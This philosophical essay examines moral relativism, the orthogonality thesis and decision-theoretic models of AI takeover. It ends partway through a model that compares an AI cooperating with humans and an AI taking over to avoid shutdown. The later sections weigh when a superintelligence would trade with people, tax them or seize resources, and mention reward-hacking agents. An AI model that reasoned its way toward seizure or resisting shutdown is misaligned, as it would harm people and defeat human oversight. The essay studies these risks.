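Harman's killer is loyal to his family, but Sharon Street, another American philosopher, considers agents with no decent values. Like Korsgaard, she thinks that reasons come from the agent's own point of view rather than from facts independent of it. But she denies that being an agent commits anyone to particular values. In her view, what you have reason to do depends on what follows from the values you happen to start with.

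In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Street discusses Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. She accepts that this Caligula, who knows all the facts and whose values are consistent, has most reason to torture people. She adds that such a character is far stranger than a one-line description suggests. Real torturers nearly always value other things too, and some of those values may count against what they do.

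A universalist could answer that even Caligula needs allies, since the real one was killed by his own guards. That gives Caligula a reason to treat his guards well, and perhaps to hide what he does from the public, but no reason to spare a prisoner whom nobody will miss.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Martians and a perfectly coherent Caligula are hypothetical, but there is plenty of evidence about whether human societies share any norms. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that people everywhere would regard them as good.

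They searched an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies, for passages about ethics and norms in 60 societies. An earlier project had picked these societies by stratified random sampling from six world regions and required at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on each. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read all the paragraphs and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The three settled disagreements by discussion, which left 962 observations.

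| Behaviour | Judged good | Judged bad | Societies with evidence (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |

The one exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other passages report that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the more extreme forms of relativism.

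Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, repeated the exercise for 256 societies, using software that counts words from a dictionary of terms for the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and how people get their food. They checked the method against the earlier hand coding, but counting words is still a crude way to find out what people approve of. The larger sample is reassuring, but the texts come from the same archive, so any bias in what ethnographers chose to write down affects both studies. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in divine punishment across 15 cultures, warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

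The score of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Curry and colleagues told their coders to count any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and it's hard to think of an equally common phrase that would have counted as disapproval. The low figure for dividing resources is probably an underestimate, because they left out general praise for sharing, and a value that no ethnographer mentioned may still have existed. Even so, if many societies had despised people for helping their relatives or returning favours, the search should have found more than one case of disapproval. The evidence therefore counts against the extreme form of descriptive relativism, on which almost any rule might turn up anywhere.

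The rules these societies share are less encouraging for a universal morality. The coding guide for property lists not stealing "from your group at least", and the guide for helping one's group includes favouring its members and going to war for it. Two tribes can both follow the rule "Defend your own people" while fighting each other over a valley. Every society may have a rule against theft without having any rule that protects outsiders.

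People can also agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. In a comment published with the 60-society study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Another commentator, the psychologist Paul Bloom, objects that much of morality, such as rules about sex and the treatment of the dead, has little to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that many sexual rules do solve problems of cooperation, for example by protecting long-term partnerships, but grant that nobody has yet shown that the theory covers everything.

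### Local solutions to the same problem

The universalist's best reply is that the remaining variation is like the difference between driving on the left and driving on the right. In a valley without police, a family that never takes revenge may be an easy target, so revenge becomes a duty. Revenge becomes a crime in a city with courts because it starts the feuds that courts exist to prevent. These codes contradict each other, but both may follow from a single demand to do whatever keeps people safe enough to cooperate, in which case the variation would not be relativism by Harman's own definition.

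Curry and colleagues expect much of the variation to be of this kind. They predict that societies will rank the seven values according to which forms of cooperation benefit them most in their circumstances. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that group solidarity sometimes overrode the duty of revenge. But they recorded only whether each value was present, so they couldn't test the prediction. Until somebody does, the reply is a promising hypothesis. It would explain little if its defenders could invent a local problem after the fact to fit any custom.

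Some moral differences are hard to explain as solutions to problems of cooperation. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Brandt's account of Hopi ethics, Harman suggests that typical middle-class Americans accept a strong demand not to cause animals needless suffering, that a typical Hopi did not, and that neither side was ignorant or irrational. Animals aren't parties to the agreement in either society, so it's unclear what problem of cooperation the two attitudes would solve.

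The philosopher David Wong takes a position between relativism and universalism. He agrees that a central function of morality is to make social cooperation possible, and that this rules out some moralities. A code that told people to betray whoever helped them would not last long. But Wong thinks several adequate moralities remain. In his comment on the study by Curry and colleagues, he suspects that "cooperation" is too broad an idea to settle which form of it suits given conditions. Morality's second function, in his view, is to offer individuals ideals of character and of a worthwhile life, which can require more than cooperation does.

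Wong's examples are conflicts between values that everyone involved recognises. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that when the two conflict, a son should follow what is right and not his father. They belonged to the same tradition and both valued family and justice. Wong sees no reason to think that every serious conflict of this sort has a uniquely correct resolution. If he's right, the need to cooperate can tell us that a society must have some rule about sons and stolen sheep, but not which one. (Rational bargainers who could all gain from several different rules face a similar problem.)

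### One species is a small sample

Even if all 256 societies fully shared the seven values, that would tell us little about rational agents in general, because all of the societies are human. Curry and colleagues attribute the shared values to our ancestors' history of living in social groups for 50 million years and as cooperative hunter-gatherers for two million. Human beings have relatives, need years of care as children, can be killed in their sleep and can't live well alone. If these facts are why we approve of helping kin and returning favours, we should expect agents to whom they don't apply to have different values.

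In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Street makes the point with other animals. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and if we had evolved as lions did, we might well approve of such killing. Smith and Kurzban mention the burying beetle, which kills some of its own larvae and feeds them to the rest.

A few of the seven values may reach further than others. Many animals defer to whoever already possesses a territory, and game theory explains this without relying on anything peculiar to humans. Two rivals who both risk injury can do better by letting the possessor keep the territory than by fighting over it. This is some evidence that respect for possession would appear among very different agents. But the explanation assumes that the agents can injure each other, and the universalist would still need to show that this is true of all rational agents.

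Artificial agents may have no relatives or childhood, so it isn't obvious which agreements they would be party to. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that forms of relativism designed for humans may need substantial revision before they apply to an AI. Lu would say a machine has its own ethics only if it could derive its own principles, intend to act on them and revise them. Harman requires less, because he counts a settled habit as an intention. On his view, a machine that reliably kept its agreements with those who kept theirs might be a party to our morality, even if its designers had trained the habit into it.

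Hendrycks proposes something similar, which he calls "identity engineering". On his theory, an AI that shared projects and years of private memories with particular people would have a self-interested stake in their welfare. This could be worth trying, but it means giving the machine a reason to care about us that it might otherwise have lacked, whereas Harman's visitors arrive with their motives already formed.

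## The orthogonality of intelligence and final goals

Harman's visitors can be intelligent enough to cross space and still care nothing for us. According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind far more intelligent than ours need not have worked out that hurting others is wrong, though many people find this hard to believe. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), with a possible agent at more or less every point.

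The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid and could alter itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need, say, twenty years to check what it wants. This version still covers goals such as making paperclips or being cruel.

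"Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction and planning, which Parfit's Tuesday man could have. Some philosophers prefer a definition that excludes anyone with absurd or vicious aims. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article, replies that a machine able to enclose a star in solar collectors would be no less powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

### The debt to Hume

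Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Suppose the paperclip machine comes to believe that dismantling its neighbour is wrong. If Hume was right, this belief won't affect what the machine does unless it also wants to avoid doing wrong. So even if great intelligence always led to true moral beliefs, it might not lead to good behaviour.

Bostrom uses Hume's theory as support, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also plan very well without ever forming those beliefs, because it lacks whatever faculty grasps moral facts. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

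The appeal to overriding desires is a partial concession, since a machine with a weak moral motive isn't wholly amoral and might act on that motive when little is at stake. The possibility of a missing faculty is more important because it lets Bostrom grant that there are moral facts, and even that anyone who fully understood them would act on them, while denying that a good planner has to understand them.

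### Possible, easy to build, or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- **Possibility:** for almost any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it.
- **No added difficulty:** such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and pursuing the goal is no harder for it than the goal itself makes it.
- **Likelihood:** the goals of the intelligent agents that actually come to exist will have little or nothing to do with their intelligence.

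Arbital calls the possibility claim the weak form of the thesis and the claim about difficulty the strong form. It illustrates the strong form with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would remember to eat, and we would do whatever research helped. According to the strong form, a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at this as people who want the money. This would be false if the machine had to be slightly stupid so as not to notice how pointless paperclips are. (Some goals are hopeless for anyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.)

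Neither form of the thesis is a prediction about which AIs people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending the possibility claim and then proceeding as if they had established something close to the likelihood claim. The criticism is fair, because Bostrom's arguments concern possible minds, and Armstrong points out that real AIs will come from particular teams that use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals.

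A universal morality is supposed to cover every rational agent, so one possible exception is enough to threaten it. If even one possible superintelligence could have no moral final goals, then intelligence by itself doesn't produce them. Predicting disaster from AI also requires a claim about likelihood.

### The case for possibility

Armstrong points out that scientists have ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton). This is weak evidence that intelligence and goals are independent, because all of these scientists were human. Bostrom thinks AIs could differ from us much more than aliens would. An alien presumably evolved, so it probably cares about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

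Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. The description works for any reward, so the thesis holds at least in theory. But nobody could build AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving a similar super-agent a goal and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and pursue that goal efficiently. If the super-agent would succeed, such a machine is possible.

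A sceptic can answer that the super-agent would fail because no such machine is possible. Armstrong points out that the sceptic must then also believe that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with the goal in question, that a rich society would fail to build one even if it tried for a million years, and that no human society could achieve the goal itself, however badly it wanted to. Armstrong finds this last claim especially hard to square with what we know of human nature, and it is plainly false for the goal of making paperclips.

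The paid paperclip makers differ from the paperclip machine because they want paperclips only as a means. Arbital addresses this difference by noting that both have to work out how many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce the most. A machine that can do this and then carries out the best plan doesn't need a further reason to want paperclips. It also doesn't have to be curious by nature to do science, as long as it can see that science will help.

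Such a machine, like the chess robot, has a reason to keep its goal even if it thinks the goal over. Arbital compares the machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

Another common argument is that the space of possible minds is so vast that it must contain almost anything. One sceptic on Arbital compares this to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. A theorem rules that out, and the sceptic suggests that another might show that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky answered that size is only the first and weakest of the arguments. The sceptic is right about the argument from size, but nobody has found a theorem that restricts goals in this way. The theorem Kornai hopes for would restrict what a superior reasoner can prove rather than what it wants.

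### Arguments that no mind could reject

A moral argument that convinced every mind that heard it would count against orthogonality. Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that there can't be one. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is a physical event in it, such as a transistor switching to +3 volts. So we could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at the crucial moment and sets the voltage to −3. Neither mind contains anything separate from its code that could find the code unreasonable and overrule it, so whether an argument compels assent depends on the mind that processes it.

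Roko's complaint about an impossible standard applies here too, because the grey man can also make a mind reject arithmetic. A paperclip machine that denied that two and two make four would miscount its paperclips. Yudkowsky's own example of drawing balls from a barrel is similar. After four red balls and one white, one mind puts the chance of red next at 5/7. Another follows the same laws of probability from different assumptions and arrives at 2/7. Both are consistent, but if most of the balls are red, the second will lose a lot of bets.

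So the fact that some possible mind rejects an argument matters less than whether rejecting it makes a mind worse at getting what it wants, as rejecting arithmetic does. The paperclip machine seems to lose nothing by rejecting "Other people's suffering matters in itself", as long as it can still predict what suffering people will do. It may lose a trading partner by rejecting "Keep your agreements", but that gives it a self-interested reason to keep them, like the one Hobbes offered the Foole.

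### What the thesis leaves standing

The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute the argument from shared self-interest, because that argument allows agents to have any final goals. Armstrong himself expects most agents to benefit from being able to cooperate with others of similar ability. But he adds in a footnote that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose. If the thesis is true, we can't count on the AI's intelligence to give it a moral motive to keep cooperating.

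The thesis isn't a form of moral relativism either. Arbital describes a paperclip machine that takes people apart for their atoms. The machine only works out which action leads to more paperclips. It makes no judgment about what is right, how much human life is worth, or whether its values are better justified than ours. We can't learn whether there are moral truths by watching it, just as we can't learn whether there is good music by watching a pocket calculator.

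The orthogonality thesis also allows for benevolent machines. If an intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, it can have the goal of helping others, and a machine that cared about others for their own sake could be just as intelligent as one that didn't. But the thesis contradicts the view that anyone who understands what is right must be moved to do it.

### Moral truths that motivate

That view is part of the most direct case against orthogonality. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), takes a version of it from the mathematician Olle Häggström:

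1. There are objective moral truths.
2. It is possible to know them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

The premises are respectable. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of the specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view in premise 1. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, the view in premise 3, and 45 per cent rejected it. But Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers hold both views than one might expect from these figures. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and accept that other motives can outweigh this motivation.

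Dung's main reply is to grant internalism in its strongest form. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice without ever feeling the slightest urge to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist but say that the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgments. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism affects only how we describe this machine and doesn't rule it out, which Dung says "is not comforting."

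A realist might object that the machine would then lack knowledge that a superintelligence should have. But if knowing a moral truth requires caring about it, the machine could lack this knowledge and still predict everything people will say and do about morality. Bostrom is willing to call such a machine less than fully rational. For this to count against his thesis, the realist would have to show that the failing makes the machine worse at planning or prediction.

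*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another forum post, quotes a different worry from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If we accept the "practical version" of the thesis, he says, we can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. This has some force against the likelihood claim, because learning does seem to improve people. But it may do so because most people already care about others to some degree, in which case it need not improve every possible mind. Someone who cares about animals will treat lobsters differently after learning that they feel pain, while a sadist would learn only that he can hurt them.

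### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but argue that it can't support the usual argument for AI risk. That argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The first seems to require general intelligence like ours, only more of it. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

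Müller and Cannon doubt that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could threaten people and yet never question its goal. A program that only finds good chess moves is no threat to anyone. To become one, it must consider things outside the game and notice that it could win by seizing more computers or killing its opponent. If it can think that broadly, they see no reason why it couldn't also ask whether winning is worth it. They imagine an improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and find it arbitrary to suppose that it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

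A program whose final goal is to win at Go has a reason to think about being turned off, because that affects whether it wins. It can also understand that people consider some things more important than Go, and use this to predict what they will do. But it has no goal by which anything is more important than winning.

Müller and Cannon's own examples fit this reply, because in each one the person takes a wider view to serve another goal they already had. An adult playing chess with a child may step back and decide to let the child win so that the child has fun, and a general may give up a battle to win the war.

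Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its final goals but might have no motive to change them. Humans do reflect on their goals and revise them, however, which supports Müller and Cannon. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be more like the drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Bostrom suspects that we let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are. A machine with many vague and conflicting goals might well revise them as we do. So Müller and Cannon give us some reason to doubt that a typical general intelligence would be as single-minded as the paperclip machine, but no reason to think that such an intelligence is impossible.

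Even an AI that reflected on ethics might reach conclusions we would not welcome. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. They think a superintelligent being might accept these arguments, though it might not need to harm anyone to act on them.

### Learning to reason and learning to care

Moral concern may be a by-product of becoming intelligent. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that the capacities to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features of a situation may develop from the same root. He pointed to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

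Dung answers that this confuses moral reasoning with moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering "What ought I to do?" and have no interest in doing it. This refutes the idea that skill at moral reasoning makes a system good. It is less effective if Railton means that learning shapes what a system cares about. A machine that acquired some concern for others while learning to think would have that concern among its final goals and would protect it, as Gandhi protects his.

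Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Dung offers some evidence. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward, and the system learns behavior that earns more of it. They can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including rewards that make no sense. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points indefinitely by skillfully moving in circles instead of playing the game. In these cases, the goal and the ability to reach it vary independently. But Dung leaves open whether this also holds for the broad abilities of a superintelligence, since training on some rewards might not produce them.

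### Do intelligence and values develop together?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real minds never separate intelligence from values in the way the orthogonality thesis supposes. Animals evolved both together because both served survival and reproduction. An animal's senses pick out food and danger and largely ignore the rest, rather than building a neutral picture of the world. A bitter taste is both a bad experience and a prediction of illness.

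Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs values to determine what is relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in some 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer can examine all these possibilities, so a mind has to ignore nearly all of them from the start. AI researchers call this the frame problem. A machine that judged every possibility only by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish evaluating them.

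The chess example counts against this conclusion. Chess programs play far better than any human without examining every possible game, and their only goal is to win. They have to judge which positions look promising, but these judgments serve that goal and contain nothing moral. As Heylighen would say, the real world is much more open-ended than a chessboard, and such shortcuts don't carry over easily from one problem to another. But this shows only that a paperclip machine would need a great many rules of thumb. Natural selection produced the rich values of animals by favouring whatever helped them leave descendants, which suggests that a very simple criterion can give rise to a very complicated mind.

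Heylighen also argues, independently of the frame problem, that large language models learn values together with knowledge because both come from the same texts. These models learn to continue human texts plausibly, and human authors mostly write what their readers will find acceptable. So a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn such killing. If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, Heylighen puts the chance that it will propose using human flesh at zero.

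This is a good reason to expect language models to start out with something like human values, but a probability of zero is too confident. The human writing they learn from also includes crime novels and military plans. Developers then train the models by reinforcement, and Heylighen accepts that systems trained this way exploit loopholes in their rewards. In any case, the argument concerns only what is likely for one kind of machine, and a civilisation of plunderers could train an equally clever model on its own literature.

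### Selection for intelligence

The April 2026 forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, but says such a machine is unlikely to last. It argues that when agents compete and rebuild themselves over long periods, those that value intelligence for its own sake will beat those with trivial goals.

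Part of the post's argument is that a goal like making paperclips takes effort to interpret. "Paperclip" is a rough human idea of a bit of bent wire, so as the machine's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what the word applies to. A rival that simply wants to be more capable doesn't have to do this. The post also points out that evolution gave humans simple drives for status and exploration, which intelligence turned into category theory and the Large Hadron Collider. A machine's goal might outgrow its original form in the same way.

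Keeping a goal such as making paperclips seems unlikely to put an agent at much of a disadvantage. An agent able to run industry on the scale of a solar system could presumably store that goal easily. It could also behave just like its rival for a billion years, gathering resources and improving itself, and start making paperclips afterwards. The post's reply is that what matters is whether the goal survives all that reflection and rebuilding, which nobody knows. One reader doubted that competition favours intelligence at all, since ants are very successful without much of it.

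The post treats as crucial the objection that a machine with a stupid goal might win early, gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to get its way whatever everyone else does) and shut competition down. The post replies that such a machine would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. All of that takes intelligence, but the machine could value its intelligence purely as a means to its goal.

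If the post is right, the agents that survive will share the final goal of increasing their own intelligence. This would be a universal value of sorts, but not a moral one. Each agent would want greater intelligence for itself, as each runner in a race wants to win, and the post doesn't claim that the agents would be kind to humans.

### Values that consume everything

Competition might favour agents with worse values, a possibility the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in a public lecture, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). He starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. For example, someone who wants a happy universe and a machine that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way, and differ only in what they finally do with them. If the assumption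 holds, good values don't put an agent at a competitive disadvantage.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main example is "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. The paperclip machine wouldn't do this, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. If being faster also let the locusts grow 1 per cent more than everyone else in every round, their relative size would double in about 70 rounds.

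Carlsmith distinguishes the locusts' case from an arms race, in which both sides would rather spend less on weapons and so have something to gain from an agreement. The locusts want the waste itself, so they have nothing to gain from agreeing to waste less, and Gauthier's bargainers, however rational, could not persuade them to do so.

Ordinary moral scruples can also be a disadvantage. Agents that refuse to lie or steal have fewer strategies, and agents that protect fragile humans give enemies a target. If the most effective strategy causes great suffering, a decent agent will hesitate to copy it. The universalist hopes that such restraint attracts enough partners to make up for these disadvantages, but it might not against rivals who don't want partners.

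How much of this happens depends partly on physics, because slower and kinder settlers can keep what they have if a settled galaxy is easy to defend. Carlsmith also thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, since they would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and might be conscious. Still, he concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over which values compete. This also frightens him, because whoever has that much control could become a tyrant.

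In a December 2025 keynote (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for nearly the opposite view. He says human kindness is a product of fierce competition. People who formed groups beat people who fought alone, and affection helped hold the groups together, as did anger at cheats. He adds that competition doesn't make everything alike, because when one species spreads, others evolve to exploit or resist it. This is why the ocean contains many kinds of plankton. He expects competing AIs could develop cooperative values for the same reasons.

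Millidge specifies that the agents need roughly equal power, gains from trade, ways to stop cheating, memories of how others have behaved, and good communication. They must also be unable to calculate the best move in every situation. Rules such as "Do not steal" are useful shortcuts for us because we can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit us. A machine that could work this out would not need the rule. Like Hume's sensible knave, it would break the rule when it expected to benefit, and it would have a much better chance of getting away with it.

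Machines might not meet several of these conditions. Millidge acknowledges that an AI devoted to paperclips and another devoted to staplers would have less to trade than two humans with many interests. But agents may not need to be close to equal in power. An agent that is stronger than any other can still be weaker than all the others together, which gives it a reason to keep their goodwill.

The evidence for cooperative values is better than the evidence for Carlsmith's locusts, since evolution produced kindness and no one has ever observed such a locust. But that evidence comes from animals that couldn't copy themselves and were seldom much stronger than the rest of their group combined. One commenter on Millidge's talk also saw no reason to think that the machines would extend their trust and affection to humans. Loyalty within a group can make its members more dangerous to outsiders,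 as wolves' loyalty to their pack makes them better at killing elk.

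## When convergent instrumental goals favour trade and when they favour seizure

An agent that wants resources as a means to something else will trade for them or seize them, depending on which leaves it with more. Wolves don't trade with elk, because nothing an elk could offer them is worth as much as its meat. Waser and Hall expect intelligent agents to find that their neighbours are worth more as willing partners. The argument for a universal ethics therefore depends on how often trade leaves an agent with more than seizure would.

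Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, answered Waser and Hall with a mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state, and at every step the agent picks an action for each region. Some actions need resources, some use them up and some produce more, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region on another. "Resources" covers energy and matter, but also technology and anything else that makes new actions possible. A plan's score is the sum of the values the agent assigns to each region's final state, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest score.

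An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. The pi machine is presumably indifferent to a meadow. Suppose it can do something in the meadow that returns the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Suppose also that the surplus would let it do better elsewhere than it could have done without the meadow. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then includes taking resources from the meadow, despite the machine's indifference to it. Caring a little about the meadow wouldn't change this, unless the machine could lose more by spoiling the meadow than it would gain elsewhere.

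They admit that the proofs are easy and that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already agreed with Omohundro. But the results make clear that anyone who thinks a powerful AI would simply ignore us has to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. Showing that space contains far more energy than the Earth isn't enough, because an agent can take both. A net loss seems unlikely, since sunlight brings each square metre of land around ten million joules a day, and the plants and animals on an average square metre contain about a hundred million joules more.

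The theorem weakens Waser and Hall's position less than it seems to, because it concerns whether the agent gets resources from the region, not how. An agent that buys ore from the people who live there also gets resources from the region. Whether it will buy the ore or take it depends on what it would gain from each.

### A universe of six bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits that start as 0 or 1. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much it cares about each region.

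Suppose humans live in a region with three bits, each of which the agent gives a weight of 0. The other region has three bits with a weight of 1, all currently set to 0. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the humans' region alone, it has to burn one of the bits it cares about to flip another to 1. Burning the third bit would leave it nothing to flip, so it ends up with a utility of 1. If it burns the three bits in the humans' region instead, it can flip all three of the others and get a utility of 3.

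Now let the humans offer a trade, which is an addition to the original example. They will supply two units of energy from a source that only they can use, in return for some service that costs the agent nothing. Trading gives the agent a utility of 2. Suppose also that the humans will resist if the agent attacks, and that the fight will cost it *c* in utility. Seizure then pays only when

3 − *c* > 2

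or in other words when *c* is less than 1. An agent that expects serious resistance will trade, and one that can take the bits without much of a struggle will take them.

Repeated trade makes seizure even less attractive. With a second delivery of energy, the agent could flip its last bit and reach 3 without fighting, so even a very small *c* would be enough to prevent a fight. The original Bit Universe doesn't allow this, because its stock of bits is fixed and nobody produces anything.

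Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that rational agents will cooperate only as long as cooperation brings them more than force or other means would. They grant that Waser's view is reasonable for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their model, however, assumes a practically all-knowing agent that treats everyone else as part of an environment whose reactions it can predict, and it leaves out bargaining and revenge.

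### Stealing from people who produce things

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) also accounts for production and the future. He imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips, needs zinc for them, and cares nothing for the humans who own the zinc. If the humans would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the AI can expect punishment and will buy its zinc. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

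If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival's territory. A patient AI will then take only a little, so that they stay. If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI will tax them. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything this year, *T* what it gets each year from taxes, and *s* what it can still take each year after it has taken everything once, since people who expect to lose whatever they make will make less. The AI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of income for every year it has to wait. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything when

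δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, this becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI will tax people if δ is at least one half. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. It might even limit its own powers, for example by fixing the tax rate in advance, to encourage people to produce more. (The same reasoning would lead an AI that enslaved people to feed and educate them.)

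In the last case, the AI has only one chance to steal. Thompson borrows a solution from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. People produce only what they need to live on, and make more only if the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so a patient AI will pay. By the model's payoffs, humans do as well here as under a government that can punish theft, though Thompson calls this the bleakest case. This is because they decide how much to produce before the AI decides what to take, a choice Thompson doesn't give them when the AI is a monopolist.

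Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would occur only if humans could neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and the AI were impatient. But the model also assumes that *T* is greater than *s*. Suppose the AI could take over the zinc mines, run them with robots and earn 7 a year. The inequality becomes 3δ ≥ 4, which is impossible because δ is less than 1, so even the most patient AI would take the mines. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI has better things to do than produce zinc. As with Hall's widgets, this doesn't show that the humans' work is worth more to the AI than their land and energy.

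Thompson's AI also never trades when it is too strong to punish and can come back next year, because it can get zinc by taxing people without giving them anything in return. The model therefore gives some reason to hope that a powerful AI would let people live, though it would steal a moderate amount from them every year. It gives hardly any reason to expect the AI to follow the norms that Waser and Hall had in mind.

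### Patience and the off switch

Hall also thought that a long future would make AIs behave better. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gets the opposite result. In this model an AI earns one unit of reward at every step, and at every step there is a probability *p* that humans will shut it down for good. It can instead take over, which means giving up one step's reward and paying a single cost *C*, after which it is safe forever. If γ is its patience per step, the two policies are worth

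cooperating: 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

taking over: γ/(1 − γ) − *C*

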